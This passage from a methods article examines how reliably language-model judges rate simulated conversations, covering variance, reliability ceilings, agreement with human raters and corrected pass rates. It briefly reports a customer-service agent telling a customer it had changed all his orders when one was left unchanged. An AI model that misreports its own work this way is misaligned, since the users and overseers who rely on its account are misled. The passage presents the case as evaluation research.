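A flatmate service wants to know which pair is best, not how well pairs do on average. If the same judge rates all of them, its offset has no effect on the order. With one reading per rollout, and the residual in place of the judge's repeat noise, the earlier formula for the reliability of a scenario's average becomes

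reliability = V_S / (V_S + (V_R + V_E)/n)

With the GPT-5.2 figures and one rollout, the reliability is 0.021/0.275, or 0.076. The scores would put two randomly chosen patients in the right order 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five rollouts raise the reliability to 0.29, and 49 raise it to 0.8. The design that was almost perfect for estimating the average score is close to useless here because the goal is now to measure the differences between patients, which were only a minor source of error before.

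If all five judges read every rollout, 17 rollouts are enough to reach 0.8. This takes 85 readings instead of 49, but it is much cheaper if conversations cost more than readings.

Both numbers assume that the residual is pure noise. Part of it may be a judge's consistent bias for or against certain patients, which recurs in every rollout. If such biases make up more than 2.5% of the residual variance, a single judge's ratings cannot reach a reliability of 0.8 as a measure of the panel's rating, however many rollouts are run. Using every judge on the panel for each scenario solves this, because the average of their biases is part of the panel's rating of that scenario.

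By contrast, having judges take turns across scenarios makes the ranking worse when each scenario has only one rollout. A patient whose session goes to Claude looks about 0.4 to 1.1 points worse off than one whose session goes to another judge, for reasons unrelated to the patient. Reliability falls from 0.076 to 0.052 (0.021/0.407).

Pairs of flatmates probably differ from each other more than GPT-5.2's therapy sessions do. If the scenario variance were ten times as large and everything else stayed the same, five rollouts would reach 0.8. Researchers can estimate the scenario variance with a pilot study that runs a few dozen scenarios several times each, before they divide the rest of the budget.

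### Why rollouts dominate in one study and judges in another

Rollouts were almost always the largest source of variance in the simulated phone calls of Bogavelli and colleagues, while judge offsets were the largest source in the therapy sessions. The results differ mainly because the phone-call study covers only repeated readings by one judge, whose offset is the same every time and so adds nothing to the measured variance. The therapy study compared five judges, so its measured variance included the differences between their offsets.

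The two results also describe different quantities. The phone-call shares are for single scores, whereas the 96% is for an average over 50 scenarios, and averaging shrinks every component except the judge's offset. For a single therapy score, the shares are 5% for the scenario, 12% for the rollout, 32% for the judge's offset and 51% for the residual.

The difference in design doesn't explain everything, because rollouts also varied less in the therapy sessions. Their standard deviation was 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 5% of the scale. In the airline calls, one agent's scores for the progress of the conversation varied by 23% of the scale. *CyclicJudge* suggests that random differences between replies average out over a ten-turn session, though phone calls also have many turns. Another possible reason is that one misheard booking code can make a call fail outright, while a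 therapist's manner stays much the same from session to session. Neither study tested these explanations.

When two agents face the same scenarios, any difficulty that affects both equally cancels out of the comparison. But Bogavelli and colleagues found that some scenarios were harder for one agent than for another, and this interaction accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance on the measures they tested. Only more scenarios can average it out, which is another reason to prefer new scenarios to repeated rollouts when comparing agents.

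### The ceiling on what a single judge can measure

A judge that is stricter with everyone does no harm to a ranking of assistants, but a judge that favours some assistants does. *Ask Which, Not How Good* works out what follows from this for studies with one judge. Let V_A be the variance between the AI systems being compared and V_AJ the variance of the judges' particular leanings towards or against individual systems. As the number of test items grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking by one judge approaches

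V_A / (V_A + V_AJ)

and can never exceed it. Every other source of error shrinks as the number of items grows, but V_AJ shrinks only with the number of judges.

Anand estimated this ceiling for 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). Nine judges each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. Leaving out these three gives a panel of six current models, which is closer to what a researcher would choose today.

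| Test items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine-judge panel | Judges needed for 0.8, six-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Items chosen because systems' scores differ on them | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 items. A reliability figure for a judge means little unless the researcher also states which other judges could have been used in its place. The six current models come from only two developers, so they may share preferences that would show up with a wider panel. The MT-Bench ceiling with nine judges also depends on the choice of systems, and falls from 0.600 to 0.404 if the three prompts for each model no longer count as separate systems.

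Better instructions can raise the ceiling without extra calls. Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own, which has a 10-point scale and includes reference answers for some questions. With the same systems, items and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

Anand also calculated how best to divide a fixed number of calls on MT-Bench. The best split was 30 items and four judges for 120 calls, 60 items and six judges for 360 calls, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080 calls. In each case it was best for each judge to read each answer only once. Several copies of the same judge can't replace different judges, because the same model accessed through two providers differed at most 5% as much as two different current models did.

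These items are all fixed benchmark prompts rather than simulated conversations, and nearly all the analysis uses one answer per system and prompt. Any differences that would appear if a system answered again are therefore counted in the other components. Those differences would probably be larger in simulated conversations, so the best design would include more rollouts than these figures suggest. The ceiling applies to any ratings because it follows from the algebra, but its value for simulated conversations is unknown.

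### Does pairwise rating avoid the problem?

Anand also had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 of the prompts. The judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, and they saw every pair in both orders. They disagreed far less than when they gave scores, and the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. After Anand removed the oldest models, the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974.

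The drawback was that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This order effect is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. It also varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one of them, so subtracting 8.6 points wouldn't reliably correct the results of a study that always shows the new system's answer first.

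The reliability ceiling is as high as 0.986 because the systems in this experiment differed widely, with win rates from 10% to 87%. The same variance components imply that, even with unlimited items, a single judge could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more. This fits Yagubyan's finding that judges often changed their verdicts when comparing two answers of nearly equal quality.

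The judges may also agree because they are biased toward the same irrelevant features. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested this with four open models from 2024. Another model rewrote the losing answer from each pair to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but overtook its rival in only 9% of cases when the judges scored each answer separately. Some rewrites may have been real improvements, which a pairwise judge would be right to prefer.

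In a second test, the judges assessed only whether answers followed formatting instructions. A program had confirmed that both answers in each pair followed all of them, so neither was better on that criterion. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. If all judges favor confident wording, a pairwise study can be highly reliable and still rank the worse assistant higher.

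For simulated conversations, each comparison also depends on which two rollouts the judge reads. A researcher with ten rollouts of Mara with Deniz and ten of Mara with another candidate can make ten comparisons, using each rollout once, and show the judge Deniz's conversation first in five of them. This cancels the average order effect without extra readings, just as having judges take turns cancels their average offsets.

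## How is a judge checked against human raters?

Researchers check a judge by having people rate some of the same transcripts and measuring how closely the judge's ratings match theirs. Comparing judges only with one another shows how much they disagree, but not which is right. One of the main research questions in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou et al., 2023) was how far GPT-4 could replace people in rating social interactions. The paper specifies the exact version of GPT-4, which matters because a check of one version doesn't cover the next. GPT-4 also played some of the characters it rated. A judge that is too generous to its own conversations can still agree well with people overall, so researchers should check agreement separately for each system it rates.

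### The procedure

A careful check has six steps:

1. Choose transcripts from the whole range of scores, including bad conversations.
2. Set some of them aside. Use only the others to improve the judge's instructions.
3. Have at least two people rate every held-out transcript with the judge's rubric, without seeing each other's ratings or the judge's.
4. Calculate how closely the people agree with one another. This is the human ceiling.
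5. Calculate how closely the judge agrees with each person, using the same coefficient.
6. Give a confidence interval for both results.

A random sample often contains too few bad conversations to show whether the judge recognises them. If 5% of the Mara and Deniz rollouts end in a quarrel, 60 random transcripts will contain about three quarrels. Adding more transcripts with quarrels solves this but also changes kappa, which depends on how common each rating is, so the researcher should report the mix of transcripts along with the result.

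The held-out transcripts protect against choosing instructions that scored well by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of the judge's instructions on the same 60 transcripts. If every version is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the best one will appear to be right about 90% of the time on those transcripts, but it will be right only about 80% of the time on new ones.

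### An agreement study of simulated phone calls

Bogavelli and colleagues followed most of these steps for the judges of their simulated phone calls. For each measure, they collected 100 to 147 examples to develop the instructions. Some were ordinary conversations, and others had been written by language models to contain particular faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 then labeled each example. If all three agreed, their rating counted as correct, and if not, a person decided.

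The researchers then chose a judge for each measure, partly by its accuracy on these examples. This was not an independent test for the text-only measures, because the candidates were the same three models that had supplied the labels. Accuracy alone can also mislead when some ratings are rare. On conciseness, Claude was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.2 (90.8% against 92.3%) but did worse on the rarer ratings. Its macro F1 score, which gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones, was 73.4%, against 84.0% for GPT-5.2.

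The researchers had two expert linguists rate every conversation in a separate set of 63 per measure. The table shows kappa, with 95% intervals in brackets. For the three measures rated from 1 to 3, kappa is weighted so that a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one.

| Measure | Judge and linguists | Between the linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to instructions and records | 0.836 (0.729–0.915) | 0.740 (0.566–0.870) |
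| Progress of the conversation | 0.845 (0.753–0.911) | 0.769 (0.627–0.875) |
| Conciseness | 0.823 (0.754–0.874) | 0.825 (0.749–0.881) |
| Correct pronunciation | 0.777 (0.704–0.835) | 0.754 (0.685–0.817) |

The judges agreed with the linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other, or better. The intervals come from a bootstrap and cover the middle 95% of 10,000 recalculated kappas. Each kappa is calculated from 63 conversations drawn at random from the 63 available, allowing repeats. The draw has to use whole conversations because ratings of turns in the same conversation tend to be alike.

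The intervals overlap too much for the study to show that the judges agree with the linguists better than the linguists agree with each other. For faithfulness, the interval for agreement between the linguists is 0.30 wide, and halving it would take about 250 conversations.

Bogavelli and colleagues also checked whether the judges were consistently stricter or more lenient than the linguists. Such an offset would lower weighted kappa but hardly change the rank correlation. The two measures differed by at most 0.008, so any offset was probably small.

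The benchmark's main results are pass rates, so the line between passing and failing matters more than the full scale. When rating the progress of the conversation, the judge and the linguists had a kappa of 0.845 on the three-point scale but 0.664 for pass or fail. The linguists agreed with each other even less, at 0.553. A researcher who uses ratings to make a yes-or-no decision should therefore check agreement on that decision.

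The study's main weakness is that when the linguists rated the text measures, they could see what all three candidate judges had written about each conversation, though not which model had written what. The researchers showed them these analyses because people had trouble finding subtle faults in long transcripts without help. The linguists checked the reasoning against the transcript, but two people who read the same analyses tend to notice the same faults and miss the same ones. This can raise their agreement with each other and with the judge.

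The linguists rated pronunciation from the audio, without seeing any judge output. They agreed with the judge least on this measure, but rating pronunciation is also a different kind of task, so we can't infer from the gap how much the judge's analyses influenced the linguists' other ratings. The study could have measured that influence by having the linguists rate some of the conversations before they saw any analysis.

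### Why a judge can exceed the human ceiling

On three of the four measures, the judge agreed with the linguists more closely than the linguists agreed with each other. This is possible because people make mistakes too. Suppose two people each mark 100 transcripts as pass or fail, and each gets 10 wrong, but never the same ones. They agree on 80, while a judge that makes no mistakes agrees with each of them on 90.

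There is a similar rule for correlations. If all raters make independent errors and the two people are equally reliable, then

correlation between judge and person = √(correlation between two people × reliability of the judge)

The linguists' faithfulness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.756 with each other. If all errors were independent, a perfectly reliable judge would therefore reach a correlation of √0.756, or about 0.87, with each linguist. The actual judge came close, at 0.844. But the linguists had read the judge's analysis, so their errors may not have been independent of the judge's.

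A judge can also reach the human ceiling while making obvious mistakes. As Bogavelli and colleagues point out, when two people disagree and the judge sides with one of them, the judge gets credit for that agreement but the people don't. Suppose two people agree on 80 of 100 pass-or-fail verdicts, and the judge contradicts both of them on 10 of those 80. On the other 20, it has to agree with one person or the other. Its average agreement with a person is then

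(70 + 20/2) / 100 = 80%

This equals the human ceiling, even though the judge disagreed with one in eight of the verdicts on which both people agreed. Those ten transcripts are the most useful to read because they are the most likely to contain real errors by the judge.

### Agreement depends on what the judge rates

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) had a simulated user ask AI coding agents to fix software problems. The user's opening message left out important details, so the agent had to ask for them. Language models made several kinds of judgement about the dialogues, which the researchers compared with human ratings.

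Agreement was highest for the narrowest question, whether a message from the agent asked for information, with a kappa of 0.87. Kappa was 0.70 for the naturalness of a whole dialogue, rated from 1 to 3, and 0.51 for coherence. To rate coherence, a judge has to decide whether each turn follows from the previous ones and whether the turns together lead towards a solution. *ToolTurns* reports a similar pattern, with a kappa of 0.68 for whether the assistant met a request and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue.

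A judge that agrees only moderately with people on single dialogues can still be useful for ranking systems, because averages vary less than single ratings. King and Flanigan compared 12 systems, or 66 pairs, using 30 human-rated dialogues per system. In 51 pairs, people rated one system significantly more coherent than the other, and the judge ordered 43 of those pairs (84.3%) the same way. For naturalness, the judge matched people's order in all 42 pairs with a significant difference.

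These percentages leave out the pairs that people rated about equally, which are the hardest to rank. A developer who wants to know whether a small change improved an assistant therefore can't count on an 84% chance of a correct answer. The judge also got eight pairs wrong for coherence even though people saw a clear difference.

Some qualities are hard to judge even in a single line of dialogue. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. They compared candidate judges' ratings with human ratings on 50 examples. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for the intention behind a reply and 0.35 for its style, even after extensive work on the prompt. The correlations were above 0.5 for whether the reply matched the real one in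 meaning and in information.

The difference may arise because meaning and information are easier to compare with a reference text than intention and style are. But with 50 examples, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.57, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Gandhi and colleagues kept only the two criteria with higher agreement. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so they used Qwen 2.5 3B, a much smaller model whose scores on these criteria correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. Agreement with another judge is a poor substitute for agreement with people. If Claude's scores correlate at 0.5 with people's, and Qwen's correlate at 0.5 with Claude's, the correlation between Qwen's scores and people's could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

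The trained model learned to write long, repetitive replies that Qwen rated highly, but in a blind comparison people never preferred them to the real ones. The 50 examples had come from ordinary human dialogues, but a judge needs checking on the kind of text it will rate, which here included replies a model had learned to write for a high score.

### When the human raters disagree

Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, simulated the conversations that French medical students practise for their clinical exams. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge and checked it against six people without medical training. Each person rated four dialogues, so 12 dialogues had two human ratings each. The table shows the intraclass correlation among the human ratings, and two correlations between the judge's scores and the average human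 rating.

| Quality | Agreement between people | Judge and people, ordinary correlation | Judge and people, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The intraclass correlations are near zero, so the average of two ratings is mostly noise and has little signal for a judge to match. The correlation of 0.76 for coherence is statistically significant, but with only 12 dialogues a few extreme scores can produce a high correlation, and the rank correlation is much lower. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the judge is good or bad. To find out, the researchers would first need a clearer rubric, better-trained raters or more ratings per dialogue.

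The judge did better with a checklist of specific actions, such as whether the student asked about allergies. On 67 recorded dialogues, the intraclass correlation between judge and human evaluator was 0.41. It was 0.85 for exercises in which the student only talked to a patient and had no documents to interpret. A checklist leaves less room for interpretation than a five-point scale for naturalness. But the evaluators in the recorded sessions were medical students, unlike the earlier raters, so the checklist may not explain the whole improvement.

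### How 86.7% agreement can give a kappa of 0.19

Kappa, like alpha, can also be low because the transcripts are too similar. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well emotional-support chatbots remember earlier conversations. GPT-4o rated the dialogues from 1 to 5, and people rated 30 dialogues from each of two versions of a chatbot. For the version that read the user's full history, GPT-4o and the people gave the same rating 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. For the version that looked up only the most relevant earlier conversations, they gave the same rating 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19.

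Chen and colleagues explain that people gave nearly all these dialogues the highest rating. The invented counts below show how this can happen with 30 dialogues.

| | Judge gives 5 | Judge gives 4 | Judge gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives 5 | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| Person gives 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ratings match in 26 of 30 cases, or 86.7%. Three pairs differ by one point and one pair by two, so the average squared difference is (3 · 1 + 1 · 4)/30 = 0.233. If we paired the same ratings at random, the average squared difference would be 0.287, which is hardly larger because almost everything is a 5. Weighted kappa compares the two:

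κ = 1 − 0.233/0.287 = 0.19

A judge that gave every dialogue a 5 without reading it would match the human rater in 29 of 30 cases (96.7%) but have a kappa of 0. If the ratings were spread evenly over 3, 4 and 5, the same four mismatches would give a kappa of about 0.82.

Chen and colleagues call the kappa artificially low and conclude from the exact matches that the judge agrees reasonably well with people. The matches do show that the judge seldom marks down a dialogue that people like, but the sample contained hardly any bad dialogues, so it's unclear whether the judge would notice one. Low-scoring dialogues were available, since the judge gave the same chatbot an average of only 1.42 for memory when the chatbot had no access to earlier conversations. The check would have been much more informative if people had rated some of those as well.

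### When more than one rating is reasonable

These comparisons usually treat the human rating as correct, but some transcripts have no single correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers ignore this.

Suppose Deniz asks whether he can practise in the afternoon and Mara answers "We'll see." Ten people judge whether she agreed. Two think only "yes" is a reasonable reading, two think only "no" is, and six consider both reasonable. The form allows just one answer, and five of those six choose "no". The official label is therefore "no", by seven votes to three. A judge that answers "yes" counts as wrong, even though eight of the ten people find "yes" reasonable, the same number as for "no".

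Guerdan and colleagues express this as a product:

shares of the answers given = F · E · θ

Here θ lists the share of people who, on careful reflection, would accept each set of answers. The matrix E describes slips of attention, and F describes how people choose when they find several answers reasonable. Without slips, the share of "no" answers in the example is 0.2 + 0.6 · 5/6 = 0.7. Seven people certain of "no" and three certain of "yes" would also give 70%, so the votes alone aren't enough to tell ambiguity from real disagreement.

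The difference matters for choosing a judge because a judge may resolve ambiguous cases differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. They evaluated each judge on its intended use, for example whether it would block the same comments as people. The judge they selected using the usual agreement measures did 34% worse than the one they selected by taking several reasonable answers into account. This result comes from one collection of comments, so the loss for simulated conversations could be smaller or larger.

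A simple remedy is to ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. For yes-or-no questions, a "maybe" option works equally well if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. On a scale from 0 to 10, a rater could mark a range such as 5 to 7, and the researcher could count how often the judge's score falls inside it. A score can easily fall inside a wide range, so it helps to compare the judge with one that always answers 6.

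### Can a judge replace one of the raters?

Once a judge agrees well with people, researchers usually want to use fewer human ratings. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for when this is justified, using a modest number of human-rated examples. In experiments with six models and ten data sets, models could sometimes replace human raters. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones, but all the models tested are now old.

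The test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical with long transcripts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. A program draws a random sample of the transcripts, allowing repeats, and picks a fixed number of human ratings for each one. It then copies each of these panels of ratings, replacing one human rating in the copy with the judge's. It compares agreement within the all-human panels with agreement within the mixed panels, and repeats the whole process many times.

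The judge passes if the mixed panels are statistically non-inferior, meaning that the data rule out a drop in agreement larger than a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and replacing one person with the judge lowers agreement from 0.70 to 0.68. If the confidence interval for the drop runs from 0 to 0.04, the judge passes. If it runs from −0.04 to 0.08, the judge doesn't pass, because the drop could exceed 0.05. More transcripts might settle the question.

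About 100 items are often enough for the test. On real data, language models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. A pass on one rubric therefore doesn't justify using the same judge for another.

The human raters also have to agree with one another for the result to be meaningful. In the study by Bonzi and colleagues, their agreement was close to zero. Replacing one rater with a random number generator would hardly lower the agreement, so random numbers could pass the test with enough dialogues.

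### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Even a good judge makes errors, and these can shift a pass rate. Researchers can correct for them by using a sample of transcripts with both human labels and the judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true passes that the judge recognises as passes, and specificity is the share of true fails that it recognises as fails. The pass rate that the judge reports is then

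observed rate = sensitivity · true rate + (1 − specificity) · (1 − true rate)

The last term is the share of transcripts that should fail but that the judge passes by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of an assistant's conversations. In the labelled sample, it recognised 90% of the true passes and 80% of the true fails. The corrected rate is

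(0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 57%

If 57 of 100 conversations truly pass, the judge correctly passes about 51 of them (90%) and wrongly passes about 9 of the 43 true fails (20%), which adds up to the observed 60.

The correction is small here, but it can be large. The same judge would give a pass rate of 27% to an assistant that truly passes 10% of the time, and 83% to one that truly passes 90% of the time. These errors shrink the differences between assistants, so a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 7.

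The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If the 60% comes from 200 independent rollouts, and the labelled sample contains 50 true passes and 50 true fails, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points for the observed rate and 14 for the corrected rate. With unlimited rollouts, the margin for the corrected rate would still be about 10 points, and only more human labels could reduce it.

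*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge. If a judge recognises only 60% of passes and 55% of fails, the denominator is 0.15, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of almost seven points in the corrected rate. The corrected rate can even be negative or above 100%. The paper recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with their confidence intervals, so that readers can see whether the correction is trustworthy. Kappa alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the judge makes more errors on passes or on fails.

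The paper also warns against using the judge's error rates on one assistant to correct its ratings of another. Suppose assistants A and B both truly pass 57% of the time, but B writes so confidently that the judge recognises only 65% of its failures, compared with 80% of A's. The judge then reports a pass rate of 66% for B. Correcting this figure with the error rates for A leaves it at 66%, so B wrongly appears to be nine points better than A. To compare the two fairly, people have to label a sample of transcripts from each assistant.

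## Why can a judge that agrees with people still mislead?

A judge can reproduce people's ratings even when those ratings have little to do with what the researcher needs to know. A high correlation with human ratings can also hide errors in the few comparisons that a decision depends on. Two studies from 2026 show these problems, one with customer-service agents and the other with users who grow emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

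### Satisfied customers whose tasks failed

Developers often choose between versions of a customer-service agent by having simulated customers talk to each one and releasing the version that a judge scores highest. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this method at Amazon with 25 agent configurations, using models from six providers. The agents handled retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in about 3,700 conversations. A program determined whether each task had succeeded, mainly from the final database. For retail tasks, a language model also checked some statements about the conversation, but these checks changed only 4.5% of the results they applied to.

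Three people rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7 for how satisfied they would have been as the customer. Their ratings correlated at 0.85 with one another. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and GPT-5.5's at 0.83, so both judges predicted the panel's satisfaction about as well as another person would.

The customer's task had failed in 23 (57.5%) of the 40 conversations that the panel rated 5 or higher. The failure rate among all 150 conversations was 57.3%, so a high rating from people did not help predict whether the agent had done its job.

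In one retail conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, size small. The agent said it had made the changes, and he left satisfied, but it had left one order unchanged. The panel's average rating was 5.5 and the judge's rating was 7. The check gives no credit for partial success, so it counted the conversation as a failure even though the agent had made 12 of the 13 necessary tool calls correctly.

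With only 40 satisfying conversations, the 57.5% has a 95% interval of about 42% to 71%. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations is stronger evidence. It was −0.15, with an interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so any positive relationship is probably very weak.

This is partly because the panel's raters were asked to judge how it felt to be served, and were warned that an agent can feel great to deal with without solving the problem. They also saw only the messages, so they couldn't know that an order was unchanged. But the same people rated how helpful the agent seemed, and 63% of the conversations they rated highly for helpfulness had failed too.

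People can also miss a mistake that is visible in the transcript. In a separate set of maths-tutoring conversations, 12 of the 31 that people rated 8 or more out of 10 were mathematically wrong. In one with a human rating of 10, the student had to find how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly works out that one player makes 30 passes, but then congratulates the student on a total of 165, when the right answer is 330.

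*ToolTurns* found a similar gap when it ranked nine assistants. The rank correlation between dialogue quality and task success was only 0.23, even though language models judged both. GPT-5.4 mini ranked first for dialogue quality and second to last for task success. It made the fewest tool calls, which raised its efficiency score whether or not it had found what the user wanted.

A success check can also fail to match what the user wanted. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users with different personas asked agents to do things on websites. One user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent stopped to let her confirm, and she gave it 5 out of 5, but the check recorded a failure because the original task was to send the offer. Of the runs that lost points, 11.2% were requested stops like this one. Even when an agent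 met every requirement of the original task, the simulated users gave it the top rating only 62.7% of the time. Satisfaction and success are therefore worth measuring separately.

### Does it help to show the judge what the agent did?

Bodhwani and colleagues used two sets of instructions for their judges. One judge saw only the messages and rated how the conversation felt. The other also saw the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal, and was told to prioritize company rules and solving the task. Claude Opus 4.8, the study's main judge, filled both roles. The table shows how often the task had failed in conversations that each rater considered satisfying (5 or more out of 7).

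| Rater | Transcripts | Failures among satisfying conversations | Failures among all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | Panel's 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Judge shown messages only | Panel's 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Judge shown tool calls and goal | Panel's 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Judge shown messages only | Full set | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Judge shown tool calls and goal | Full set | 20.0% | 40.2% |

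On the full set, the better-informed judge halved the failure rate to 20.0%. That rate is not comparable with the panel's 57.5%, because the two sets of transcripts started with different failure rates. On the panel's own transcripts, the same judge reduced failures by only about a sixth. The judge without tool calls, which Bodhwani and colleagues regard as uninformative, reduced failures on the full set by nearly the same proportion.

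They conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it sees, not on how capable it is. But the two judges also answered different questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the instructions. *Claw-Eval* (2026) suggests that evidence alone is not enough. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message and tool call along with the grading program's code, yet missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grading system found. When it also had the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Where a fixed rule can decide whether something happened, running the rule is safer than asking a judge to apply it.

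Comparing the judge with the panel could not have revealed the problem in the Amazon study, because the judge accurately predicted ratings that were unrelated to success. Finding the problem required a record of the outcomes and the failure rate among all conversations. Without that failure rate, 57.5% could look like evidence that people prefer agents that fail.

### A conversation cut off in the middle

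To test whether ratings change when an agent is broken, Bodhwani and colleagues made 12 versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight worked normally or nearly so, and four had limits that made them fail almost every task. One of these four stopped after six steps, too few to finish any task. The panel still gave its conversations an average of 4.64 out of 7, the second-highest of the 12. A working version that completed 68% of its tasks averaged 3.24.

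If the panel's 150 transcripts were spread evenly over the versions, each average covers only 12 or 13 conversations, so the exact order means little. The high rating still makes sense, because every reply up to the cut-off seemed helpful. The judge that saw the goal and tool calls rated this version much lower, at 2.70, than the working ones, which scored between 4.07 and 4.50.

Checking whether the conversation ended normally is easy and catches every failure of this kind, but it would miss most other failures. In the full set, 96.5% of failed conversations ended normally, like the one about the T-shirts.

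The researchers also repeated the retail conversations with the same 12 versions, using GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer. The table shows failure rates, with those for all conversations calculated from the average success rates.

| Simulated customer | All conversations | Satisfying to the judge with tool calls | Satisfying to the judge without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 43.6% | 52.9% |
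| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 66.7% | 69.8% |

Bodhwani and colleagues compare the last two columns with a target of 20% and conclude that the gap between satisfaction and success does not depend on the simulator. Satisfaction is indeed a poor guarantee of success with either simulator. But satisfying conversations failed less often than average in all four cases, so the ratings carried some information about success. Some of that information may come from recognising the broken versions. The swap therefore supports a weaker claim than the panel's results do.

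### Choosing between agents that are nearly equal

The judge that saw the tool calls ranked the 25 agents well, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between its average scores and their success rates. The correlation is high partly because the agents' success rates varied so widely, from 28% to 87%. A developer usually has to choose between the current version of an agent and a slightly changed one, which is harder.

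Bodhwani and colleagues therefore compared 25 agents in pairs, which gave 298 pairs after leaving out two exact ties. In 211 of these, the success rates were at least 10 percentage points apart, and the judge preferred the worse agent in about 1%. In the other 87, it preferred the worse agent 27 times, or 31%. The judge was right on about 90% of all 298 pairs, but that figure doesn't show how unreliable it was on the close ones.

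The 95% interval for the 31% runs from 11.6% to 50.0%. It is wide because the same few models appear in many of the 87 pairs, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 87 independent tests. The judge could be anything from a useful guide to close decisions (at 11.6%) to no better than a coin toss (at 50.0%).

Some of the 27 may not be the judge's mistakes, because even a perfect judge would sometimes contradict the measured order. The success rates have standard errors of 3 to 6 points, so an agent with a measured rate of 81% may be better than one with 84%.

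Measurement noise probably doesn't explain everything, though. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all three OpenAI agents, which had success rates of 74%, 77% and 84%, above the agent with the highest rate, 87%. GPT-5.5 ranked the same three at the top. Averaging four judges also gave 27 errors, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Refusing to rank two agents whose scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

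To choose between two agents with similar success rates, the developer needs to measure those rates directly, and even that takes many conversations. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 75% requires about 1,090 independent conversations per agent. Running both agents on the same tasks can reduce this number.

This problem predates the use of language models as judges. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined BERTScore, which scores a summary by comparing embeddings. BERTScore's correlation with human rankings of summarisation systems was 0.77 over all pairs of systems but 0.42 over the 20% of pairs with the closest scores.

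### Two judges who agree overall but not within a model

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. In the control condition, the user never becomes attached to the chatbot. In three others, the user increasingly treats it as conscious, expresses affection for it, or leaves decisions to it. The fifth combines all three. Running each user in each condition five times with each of eight models produced 800 conversations of up to 12 turns.

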